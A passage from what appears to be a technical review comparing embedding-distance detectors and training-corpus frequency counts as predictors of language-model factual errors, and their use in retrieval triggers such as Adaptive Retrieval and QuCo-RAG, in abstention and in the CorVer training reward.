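| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Low probability of the whole answer | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled answers | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
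| Answer length | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

PreciseWikiQA is the closest of the four to the factual questions in this field, and on it the distances did no better than guessing and worse than answer length. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that distance measures how typical an answer is, and that a false answer can be typical because the same model produces both true and false answers. They also say the results may depend on the training data, the background corpus, the layer and the dimensionality reduction method.

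The choice of reference answers may also have made embedding distance a worse predictor of correctness. Agnimo and colleagues fitted each distribution to the answers from 1,000 training questions for the same task, whether or not those answers were correct. On the PreciseWikiQA test questions, the models were wrong between 86% and 93% of the time. If the training questions were equally hard, the distribution for that task was fitted mostly to wrong answers, and closeness to its centre would be weak evidence that an answer was correct.

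This problem could also explain the AUROCs well below 0.5 for invented entities. The models treated the entity as real in 83% to 96% of cases, so refusals were uncommon. A detector fitted to such answers would place refusals far from the centre and give them high risk scores, even though refusing is the correct response. The effect was strong for Mistral 7B, where Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.26 on this task, but the results varied greatly between models.

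Answer length may also contribute. An average over a few token vectors varies more than an average over many, so short answers tend to lie farther from the centre. In NonExistentRefusal and RAGTruth, short answers were more often correct than long ones, so a distance with this bias would rank correct answers as riskier. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.27 into 0.73, but a developer would need labelled answers to know when to reverse it. Reversal would not help on PreciseWikiQA, where the score had no relation to correctness.

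Another result suggests that the Mahalanobis distances were poorly fitted. Agnimo and colleagues combined distance with perplexity by converting each into a percentile relative to the training answers and averaging the two. On all four tasks, the average had the same AUROC as perplexity alone to two decimal places. This would happen if almost every test answer had the same distance percentile, for example because it lay farther from the centre than any training answer. With 1,000 examples and thousands of dimensions, a covariance matrix can fit the training answers so closely that all new answers appear distant. Robust density estimation should be less prone to this problem because it first reduces the number of dimensions, but it did no better on PreciseWikiQA.

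These results are good evidence against using the standard detectors without first checking them on the task, as Agnimo and colleagues also conclude. They are weaker evidence about whether a well-designed distance could identify rare entities, because the detectors measured generated answers rather than questions, and the study did not group its questions by entity frequency.

### Counting phrases in the training corpus

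Zhang and colleagues tested frequency as an error detector, but they counted phrases instead of linked entities. They had 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter RedPajama-INCITE models answer questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and CoQA. CoQA supplies a passage containing the answer, while the other two test what the model has learned. They searched the models' 1.3-trillion-token training corpus for sequences of one to five tokens from each question and for key phrases that GPT-4o had picked out, such as "Communist Manifesto", and counted how often the key phrases appeared.

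For the larger model, the question counts had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open and had no measurable relation to accuracy on CoQA. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness better than any count on all three datasets. Answer frequency did not reliably predict correctness on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where very frequent answers were often wrong.

A weak score can still be useful if it adds information to a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to identify wrong answers, some using only the answer's log-probability and others also using phrase counts. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table gives accuracy on new questions, with the standard deviation over five runs. The decision trees in the last two columns could make up to three successive splits.

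| Questions | Single cutoff on answer probability | Tree with answer probability | Tree with counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% ± 1.8 | 77.3% ± 2.6 | 78.1% ± 2.6 |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% ± 12.6 | 58.8% ± 7.6 | 72.7% ± 5.7 |
| CoQA | 69.7% ± 1.2 | 71.2% ± 1.2 | 72.8% ± 1.0 |

The gain on TriviaQA is less than a point and much smaller than the variation between runs. On NQ-Open, adding counts improved the tree by 14 points, but the gain over the simple cutoff, which was the better baseline, is 8.5 points. A small neural network improved only from 54.6% to 58.8% on NQ-Open, with variation of more than 10 points in both cases. The large variation on NQ-Open suggests that its test sets were tiny, and the reported accuracies are consistent with sets of about 33 questions.

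The classifiers with counts also received the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not explain all of the gain. Some of the gain was also unrelated to knowledge. For example, when asked when the Tower of London was finished, the model output only the label that introduces a new question in its prompt. One tree using phrase statistics isolated a group of 57 wrong answers that included many of this kind. Catching such failures is useful, but they don't show that the model lacks the fact.

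With a more lenient measure of correctness, the tree's accuracy on NQ-Open rose from 50.1% to 61.0%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points for each. This gain was smaller but less noisy. Phrase counts probably help when the answer's probability is uninformative, but this test used the same additional features, so it does not show how much of the help comes from frequency.

### Why linked entities might give better results

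Averaging phrase counts can hide a rare name, much as averaging token vectors can. Suppose a question contains seven common phrases that occur 100,000 times each, plus a person's name. If the name occurs 10 times, the average count is 87,501, and if it occurs 10,000 times, the average is 88,750. A thousandfold difference in the name's frequency changes the average by only 1.4%.

The same imbalance appears in one of the questions Zhang and colleagues used, which asks who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, published on 21 February 1848. They list five sequences from the question. "Manifesto" occurs about 1.6 million times, which is 94% of the combined count, while "21, 1848" occurs about 4,600 times and has almost no influence on the average. Taking the logarithm of each count before averaging would reduce this problem.

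Counting exact phrases also misses paraphrases, and even an accurate count of every phrase in a question would not show how often the subject appears with the answer.

However, phrase counts can cover facts that entity counts miss. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking who said "I think, therefore I am", where the quotation identifies the answer but an entity linker might find no entity. Their key phrases resembled entity names more than ordinary token sequences did, and question counts still reached only about 0.6.

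Linked counts may not do much better on a collection like TriviaQA. If questions were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 10,000 relevant documents, the earlier formula for BLOOM-176B would give the co-occurrence count an AUROC of 0.60. This estimate uses averaged data and leaves out the rarest and most common facts, but it suggests that errors in counting phrases are not the only reason for the weak result.

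The page views of PopQA subjects did better, with an estimated AUROC of 0.74 for the later version of GPT-3. PopQA covers a wider range of popularity, which makes it easier to separate known from unknown facts. If every question in a test had 100 relevant documents, the document count could not distinguish right from wrong answers, and its AUROC would be 0.5. The AUROCs of 0.74 for frequency on PopQA and 0.50 for distance on PreciseWikiQA are therefore not enough to conclude that frequency is better, because the questions and models differ.

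### Similarity to the whole pretraining corpus

Embedding distance might fail because detectors use only a small reference set. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, largely avoided this limitation by comparing test examples with every document in the Pile and in C4. They embedded the texts with a separate model, Sentence-T5, and measured each example's cosine similarity to its closest document and to its closest 1,000 documents.

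They compared these similarities with the accuracy of Pythia-6.9B, trained on the Pile, and two versions of T5, trained on C4. The tests came from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of tasks for language models. The correlation between accuracy and similarity to the closest document ranged from −0.26 to 0.14, depending on the model and the number of solved examples in the prompt. For average similarity to the closest 1,000 documents, the correlation ranged from −0.19 to 0.19. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

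Judging from the p-values, this comparison covered only about 16 tasks. Yauney and colleagues tested many correlations, so they used a strict significance threshold that only a correlation stronger than about 0.7 would have passed. The data therefore cannot rule out a moderate relation between a task's similarity to the corpus and a model's accuracy on it.

Comparing examples within the same task avoids differences in difficulty between tasks. Here too, Yauney and colleagues found that the examples Pythia answered correctly were no closer to the Pile than those it got wrong. They found the same for a T5 model given additional training on the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

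The similarity to the closest document also ignores repetition. If one page closely resembles a question, adding a thousand similar pages doesn't increase the maximum similarity, although it might help the model learn the answer. The average similarity over the closest 1,000 documents accounts for some repetition, but pages that resemble a question may not contain its answer. For example, a question about an obscure poet may resemble a thousand biographies of other poets.

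Similarity did predict accuracy when the task stayed the same and only the language changed. Yauney and colleagues translated posts from two internet forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science, and asked Pythia to identify the forum. Pythia did best in English, the main language of its training data, the Pile, and its accuracy fell gradually as they translated more of each post. In these tests, they measured similarity by comparing how often different tokens appear, so the result does not show that embedding distance would work equally well.

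When the kind of text stayed the same but the question changed to whether someone had posted before or after noon, similarity to the corpus barely changed, but accuracy fell to chance. A model can therefore fail on a question about familiar text, just as it can fail on a well-phrased question about an unknown poet.

Most of these benchmarks test reasoning or language understanding rather than recall of specific facts. Yauney and colleagues also warn that all the examples may be so similar to the corpora that the remaining differences hardly matter. They show that embedding similarity isn't automatically a good predictor even when inputs are compared with the full corpus, but we would still need the direct test on entities.

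### Distances trained on correctness labels

Vazhentsev and colleagues made Mahalanobis distance useful, but their method needs examples of right and wrong answers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. When they averaged the token vectors before measuring distance, as standard detectors do, the results were usually no better than random. Measuring each token's distance and averaging those generally worked better, especially in the middle layers.

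Vazhentsev and colleagues use labels both to choose correct answers for the reference set and to train a linear regression that predicts answer quality from the distances in every layer. The regression can weight some layers more than others, and a large distance in a particular layer can raise the predicted quality, so the method no longer assumes that answers farther from the reference set are more likely to be wrong.

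They evaluated the scores using the *prediction–rejection ratio*, which measures how much a system improves the quality of its remaining answers by withholding the riskiest ones. Withholding answers at random gives 0, and always withholding the worst remaining answer gives 1. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

| Score | Needs correctness labels | Prediction–rejection ratio |
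|---|---|---|
| Regression on token distances | Yes | 0.293 |
| Regression on relative token distances | Yes | 0.394 |
| Network trained directly on hidden states | Yes | 0.522 |
| Probability of the answer | No | 0.687 |
| Token distances and probability | Yes | 0.708 |
| Relative token distances and probability | Yes | 0.702 |
| Disagreement among sampled answers | No | 0.714 |

On TriviaQA, most of the performance comes from the answer's probability. Adding the distances raises the ratio from 0.687 to at most 0.708. The distances alone perform much worse, even after training on labels, and are also beaten by a network that learns from the hidden states without calculating distances.

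The labels clearly matter, since using only sufficiently accurate answers for the reference set improved the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on a set of medical questions and on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. But the distances help too, since the network trained directly on hidden states did worse on several other tasks. It scored 0.082 on CoQA and 0.388 on science questions, compared with 0.324 and 0.542 for the relative distances. The distances appear to summarize the hidden states compactly, so a simple regression can learn from them more reliably than a network can from the full hidden states.

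The regression also learns patterns that do not always apply to other tasks. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on ten datasets and tested it on the remaining one, the ratio for relative distances with probability fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA, below the 0.277 for probability alone. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the ratio fell from 0.816 to 0.681 but remained well above the 0.405 for probability. They did not report this test for TriviaQA, so it is unknown whether a detector trained on other tasks would help with trivia.

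Labels could improve a frequency score in the same way. A regression could learn how much weight to give mentions for each relation, or that a popular answer is more likely to be a default guess, so comparing a trained distance with a raw count would be unfair. The direct test should train both scores on the same labelled questions, or train neither, and compare the results with a classifier trained on hidden states without distances.

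### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

For text from a new domain, embedding distance is the better choice. The summarisation detectors of Ren and colleagues separated news from conversations almost perfectly. Entity counts may be uninformative when a text contains few names, and high counts would make a conversation that mentions famous people look familiar. This is strong evidence that embedding distance detects a change of domain, but weaker evidence that it predicts errors, since a model can perform well on unfamiliar text.

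For a real but rare entity, frequency probably predicts a model's knowledge better than embedding distance. Models are consistently more accurate on questions about entities with high counts, and Kandpal and colleagues found that deleting relevant text lowers accuracy on well-documented facts. The standard distances performed at chance on PreciseWikiQA. But nobody has directly compared distances for rare and common entities, and the hidden states behind many errors about obscure people are distinctive. I have only moderate confidence in this conclusion because a more suitable distance could do better than those tested so far.

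Frequency should work well for an invented entity with a unique name. The count is zero, so a system can decline to answer without deciding whether the entity is fictional or merely absent from the corpus. Frequency could fail if the invented entity has a name such as Wilson Brown, which real people also have. Hidden states can help with these cases, since Ferrando and colleagues found directions in them that respond to unknown names, but an overall distance may obscure that signal.

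The results on NonExistentRefusal do not show which score is better at recognising invented entities. Every question in the task is about an invented entity, so a perfect entity count would be zero for all of them and have an AUROC of 0.5. Such a count could separate invented entities from well-known ones, but it could not predict which invented entities a model will treat as real. The answer distances had average AUROCs between 0.30 and 0.36 on this task, but those values partly reflect how unusual a refusal is.

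Neither the subject's frequency nor a standard embedding distance is a good predictor of whether a model knows an obscure fact about a famous entity. The subject's frequency is the same for every question about it, and Cheang and colleagues found that the hidden states behind a wrong answer can look much like those behind a right one.

Counting how often the subject appears with the model's proposed answer is more promising, and Min and colleagues use this check in QuCo-RAG. But if a model wrongly gives Florence as the place where Dante died, the check would miss the error because the two names appear together so often.

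## Can frequency tell a system when to retrieve or decline to answer?

If a model probably lacks a fact, a system can search for a document that states it or decline to answer. In *retrieval*, a program finds passages related to the question, often in Wikipedia, and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval takes time and sometimes misleads the model, so a system needs a *trigger*, a rule for when to search. Entity frequency is a natural basis for this rule because the system can look it up before the model writes anything.

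### When retrieved passages help and hurt

Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models passages that always contained the answer, and these helped most on questions about rare facts. They also tested a more realistic search with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. BM25 gives more weight to words that few passages contain, so a rare name is a strong clue. With the three highest-ranked Wikipedia paragraphs in the prompt, the models became more accurate at every level of document count, and again improved most on rare facts. BM25 found the answer slightly more often for well-documented facts, probably because more paragraphs state them.

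The GPT-3 results in *When Not to Trust Language Models* show how retrieval can also do harm. Contriever, a search program that compares embeddings, chose one paragraph for each PopQA question. The table divides the questions by whether davinci-003 answered correctly with and without the paragraph. The numbers in brackets are the share of paragraphs that contained a correct answer.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
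|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% (83%) | 10% (14%) |
| Wrong without it | 17% (88%) | 49% (11%) |

Retrieval raised overall accuracy from 34% to 41%. But it also replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 10% of the questions, usually when the retrieved paragraph did not contain the answer. This risk is higher for popular entities because the model answers more of those questions correctly without retrieval. A system that always chose correctly whether to retrieve would reach 51%.

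### Adaptive Retrieval

Mallen and colleagues built *Adaptive Retrieval*, which retrieves text only when the Wikipedia page views of a question's subject fall below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each relation, choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on development questions. A model can often guess a place's country, for example, so "country" may need retrieval less often than "director".

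The best Adaptive Retrieval system answered 46.5% of PopQA correctly, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. (The paper's introduction gives the improvement as up to 10%.) The system used GenRead, which has the model write its own background passage, for popular subjects and Contriever for the rest. Adaptive Retrieval also cut GPT-3 costs by as much as half. On EntityQuestions, which has few popular subjects, it saved 15% with no loss of accuracy.

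Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little because their best thresholds made them search almost every time. In an extreme case, *When to Retrieve* (2024) found that the best single threshold for Llama 2 7B was 707,000 page views, which triggered a search for 99.86% of PopQA questions. The best threshold therefore depends on how reliable the model is compared with the search program, and developers have to set it again when either changes.

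Huang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding-Informed Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models*, compared a popularity threshold with a trigger based on embeddings. They averaged the token vectors from an early layer of Llama 2 7B and trained a classifier to predict whether retrieval would improve the answer. On PopQA, the model scored 24.6% without retrieval and 29.6% when it always retrieved. It scored 32.0% with the popularity threshold, retrieving for 70% of the questions, and 33.1% with the classifier, retrieving for 58%. A perfect trigger would have raised the score to 37.6%.

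This is some evidence that embeddings contain useful information beyond popularity. However, the classifier learned which patterns matter from labelled examples, so the result does not show that distance from a reference set would work as well.

Popularity works less well on questions from other datasets. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide when Llama 3.1 8B should retrieve, using 500 questions from each of six datasets. One classifier used only frequencies from a large text collection, including how often the question's entities and its rarest phrase appear. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of searches per question in brackets.

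| Questions | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Frequency classifier | Perfect trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.8 (0.96) | 60.8 (0.55) |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.0 (0.99) | 36.0 (0.82) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 (0.04) | 73.6 (0.36) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 37.4 (0.84) | 50.0 (0.68) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 (0.94) | 46.0 (0.71) |
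| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 (0.96) | 16.4 (0.89) |

The classifier mostly learned whether retrieval was worthwhile for a collection as a whole. It searched for nearly every question in Natural Questions and almost none in TriviaQA, and it never scored noticeably above the better of the two fixed policies. A classifier based on page views did no better. Methods based on the model's own uncertainty also scored far below the perfect trigger, so this weakness is not unique to frequency. No real trigger could match the perfect one, because the perfect one picks the correct answer even when the model got it right by luck.

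### How QuCo-RAG works

QuCo-RAG, which Min and colleagues introduced in December 2025, combines a frequency threshold with a check on what the model writes. Before the model answers, a program extracts the entities *e*₁ to *e*ₘ from the question and counts each one in the OLMo 2 pretraining corpus. The system retrieves documents if the average count is below 1,000:

[freq(*e*₁) + … + freq(*e*ₘ)] / *m* < 1,000.

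The model then writes one sentence at a time. After each sentence, a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters extracts its claims as triples (*h*, *r*, *t*), such as (Dante, born in, Florence). The system counts the 1,000-token windows that contain both *h* and *t*, and retrieves again if any pair never appears together:

min cooc(*h*, *t*) < 1.

The minimum is taken over all the triples in the sentence, so one unsupported claim is enough to trigger a search. The query contains *h* and *r* but leaves out *t* because it may be wrong. The model then rewrites the sentence using the results.

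In one test question, the system had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title is rare, so the system searched at the start. The model correctly named the director, Xawery Żuławski, but then wrote that his mother was Anna Żuławski. Those two names never appear together in the corpus, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model corrected the answer to Małgorzata Braunek.

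Min and colleagues tested three sizes of OLMo 2 on 1,000 questions each from 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They compared QuCo-RAG with four methods that use the model's internal signals to trigger retrieval. FLARE uses improbable tokens, and DRAGIN combines attention with *entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. ETC uses changes in entropy, and SeaKR uses the consistency of hidden states across several attempts. None of them measures embedding distance from a reference set. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted one.

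| Model and questions | No retrieval | One search per question | Best internal-signal method | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 20.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 32.7 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 22.6 | 29.7 | 25.1 | 35.3 |
| 13B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.5 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 41.7 |
| 13B, HotpotQA | 24.4 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 35.0 |
| 32B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.3 | 37.4 | 36.0 | 46.8 |
| 32B, HotpotQA | 22.0 | 29.5 | 30.8 | 41.6 |

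QuCo-RAG beat the best alternative by 5 to 12 points. It also searched more often, averaging 2.6 searches per 2WikiMultihopQA question with the 7B model, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 for the internal-signal methods. More searching alone does not explain the gain, since a system that searched after every sentence averaged five searches and scored only 21.1%. But QuCo-RAG also writes its queries differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how it decides when to search.

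The 7B model scored 32.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA with both checks, 30.2% without the frequency check, and 27.6% without the co-occurrence check. Min and colleagues point out that 27.6% is still better than the 23.7% from searching once for every question, even though the frequency check triggered a search for only about three-quarters of them. They infer that using frequency to decide when to search works better than always searching.

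But their results by frequency do not support this. Suppose the model had searched once for each of the 751 questions with average counts below about 1,000 and answered the other 249 unaided. Combining the published scores for those groups gives 22.4%, slightly less than the 23.5% from always searching in the same run. Some other difference between the systems, such as how they generate answers, probably explains most of the advantage.

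### Results for rare and common entities

Min and colleagues also divided the 2WikiMultihopQA questions into eight bins by average entity frequency. The table combines these bins into three groups and gives the 7B model's percentage of exact matches for each.

| Average frequency | Questions | No retrieval | One search | FLARE | DRAGIN | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 297 | 12.1 | 16.5 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 24.9 |
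| 11 to 1,000 | 454 | 22.2 | 24.9 | 26.0 | 25.1 | 32.6 |
| Above 1,000 | 249 | 24.9 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 42.2 |

For the rarest entities, FLARE and DRAGIN did hardly better than no retrieval, even though FLARE searched about 0.9 times per question and DRAGIN about 1.3 times. Min and colleagues suggest that the model lacks a signal of its uncertainty about such entities, but both systems often did search, so the problem may have been their queries. For *Polish-Russian War*, the model wrongly named Igor Maslennikov as the director. FLARE then searched for that name and found irrelevant documents.

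QuCo-RAG's gain over no retrieval was largest for the most common entities, at 17 points compared with 13 for the rarest. The frequency check does not trigger a search when the average frequency is above 1,000, so the whole gain for the most common entities must come from the co-occurrence check.

The scores without retrieval are a cleaner test of whether frequency predicts what the model knows, because accuracy after retrieval also depends on the search program, the queries and how well the model reads the results. Average entity frequency predicts the 7B model's errors with an AUROC of about 0.60, calculated from the eight bins. The counts come from the model's own training corpus, so a mismatch with another model's data cannot explain the weak result. But averaging can hide a rare entity, and multi-step questions depend on facts about people and places that the question doesn't name.

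### Models with undisclosed training data

QuCo-RAG also improved the scores of models whose training data is not public, using counts from the OLMo 2 corpus instead. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen2.5-32B scored 50.0% with QuCo-RAG, compared with 35.9% with the best alternative. GPT-5-chat scored 59.7%, compared with 50.1% without retrieval and 51.0% with one search. On HotpotQA, GPT-5-chat scored 48.4%, compared with 37.7% without retrieval and 42.9% with one search.

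Some of GPT-5-chat's gain probably comes from how it phrased its answers. With partial credit for shared words, QuCo-RAG scores 73.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA and a single search scores 70.1, a difference of 3.2 points instead of 8.7 by exact match. Phrasing probably also explains much of why OpenAI's own web search tool scored only 48.3% by exact match, since it scored 69.8 with partial credit.

Applying OLMo 2 corpus statistics to another model requires different assumptions for each check. The frequency check works only if entities that are rare in the OLMo 2 corpus are also rare in the other model's training data. The co-occurrence check assumes less, because it tests whether a claim has any support in a large body of text, regardless of what the model has learned. If GPT-5-chat invents a name for someone's mother, the absence of that pair of names from the corpus is a warning even if GPT-5-chat's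 training data differed greatly from OLMo 2's. GPT-5-chat's improvement is therefore only weak evidence that the two models have learned the same facts.

Both checks also depend on the age of the corpus. A person who became famous after the OLMo 2 corpus was collected has a low count, even if a newer model's training data covers that person in detail.

### How count-based triggers fail

A question about an obscure fact can pass the frequency check if it mentions a famous person, because one high count can raise the average above the threshold. Using the lowest count instead of the average would trigger a search, but this hardly changed QuCo-RAG's accuracy in tests, probably because the co-occurrence check caught many of the same errors later.

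Shared names inflate the co-occurrence counts as well as the entity counts. A false claim that an unknown chemist worked in Vienna may appear supported because a famous composer with the same name worked there. Linking names to entities would help, but the system would still have to work out which person the question refers to.

The co-occurrence check also misses false claims about pairs that do appear together. Min and colleagues took 200 wrong answers each on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and used GPT-5.2 to find the false sentences. The check had flagged 52% and 47% of these sentences, respectively. Of the sentences it missed, 68% and 59% linked two entities that occur together but gave the wrong relation.

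Adding a search for the exact phrase formed by *h*, *r* and *t* raised detection of these errors to 81% and 77%, and accuracy by 2.4 and 2.1 points. But it also increased the number of searches by 39% to 51%. Few true facts appear in exactly those words, so the phrase check probably flags many correct sentences too. The analysis covered only wrong answers, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

A true claim may also have a count of zero because no passage mentions both entities. For example, one page may name a director's mother and another may give her birthplace, but no page mentions both the director and that town. QuCo-RAG reduces this problem by telling the model to state one fact per sentence and by ignoring sentences that only draw a conclusion. A true claim can still have a count of zero if the model writes an inferred fact as a plain statement or if the corpus contains a name only in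 a different form.

In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked 700 sentences written by Llama 3.1 8B against external sources and grouped them by how often their entities appeared together in Wikipedia. Of the sentences whose entities never appeared together, 24% were correct. Accuracy rose with the number of co-occurrences and reached 81% for sentences whose entities appeared together at least 20 times, so errors were still common even for well-supported pairs.

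Unnecessary searches can make a model lose correct answers, although Min and colleagues argue that they only add a short delay. GPT-3 answered a tenth of PopQA questions correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. In Min and colleagues' own tests, searching once for every 2WikiMultihopQA question reduced Llama 3 8B's exact-match score from 29.5% to 12.9%. Its partial-credit score fell from 37.7 to 29.2, so answer phrasing does not explain the whole loss.

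### Declining to answer

Min and colleagues suggest using corpus counts to decide when a model should decline to answer, but they leave testing this to future work. Abstention needs a more accurate predictor than retrieval does, because a model may still give the right answer after an unnecessary search, whereas the user gets no answer if it declines.

In their results without retrieval, a simple threshold that made OLMo-2-7B decline all 2WikiMultihopQA questions with average counts below about 1,000 would avoid 614 of its 801 wrong answers but lose 137 of its 199 right ones. Only 25% of its remaining answers would be correct. A high count means the model has probably read about an entity, but that is not enough for a weak model to answer difficult questions reliably.

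A threshold would work better for GPT-3 on PopQA, where the estimated accuracy is 65% for the most popular fifth of questions. But a system that answered only those questions would still get about a third of them wrong and would decline many others it could answer correctly.

The co-occurrence count of the model's proposed answer may be a better guide. In the audit by Fan and colleagues, withholding sentences with a count of zero would remove about three false sentences for every true one. They sampled each range of counts separately, so the audit does not show how many sentences a system would withhold. A full test would measure how accuracy changes as a system declines more questions, using counts and then the answer's probability to decide which of the same questions to decline.

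### Training rewards based on corpus counts

Fan and colleagues used corpus counts to train models instead of checking their answers afterwards. Their method, CorVer, which they introduced in May 2026, uses *reinforcement learning*: the model writes several responses to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The model writes 16 responses, each with some reasoning and a final answer. A program extracts a pair of entities from each sentence and counts how often their words appear close together in Wikipedia. The reward for the sentence depends on this count *c*:

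- −0.2 if *c* = 0
- −0.1 if *c* is from 1 to 4
- 0 if *c* is from 5 to 19
- +0.1 if *c* is 20 or more.

A correct final answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so a rare but correct answer still receives a positive reward. The program applies each sentence's reward only to the tokens in that sentence. After training, the model answers from its parameters alone.

CorVer improved all six models on all five sets of factual questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, average accuracy rose from 30.3% to 37.7%. Removing only the count-based rewards from training reduced that gain, with accuracy reaching 32.6%. The counts therefore appear to account for most of the improvement, although Fan and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

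On PopQA, CorVer raised accuracy across the six models by an average of 7.0 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and 12.3 for the most popular. It helped with rare entities but widened the accuracy gap between them and popular ones. The training questions came from other collections, so the models probably did not learn most of these facts during this training. They may have become better at recalling facts they already stored, or more willing to guess.

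CorVer may make a model guess more because it penalises a refusal as heavily as a wrong answer. Fan and colleagues checked the reasoning of Llama 3.2 3B on 1,000 questions. The share of claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 83.7% to 85.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Supported claims rose from 1,292 to 1,443 while unsupported claims barely changed, from 251 to 255, so the model recalled more without clearly becoming more cautious.

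They also tried adding the relation to the corpus search, as Min and colleagues had done for retrieval, but this lowered the model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 66.2% to 61.3%. False alarms may do more harm in training, where they penalise the model for writing true sentences, than in retrieval, where they only trigger an extra search.
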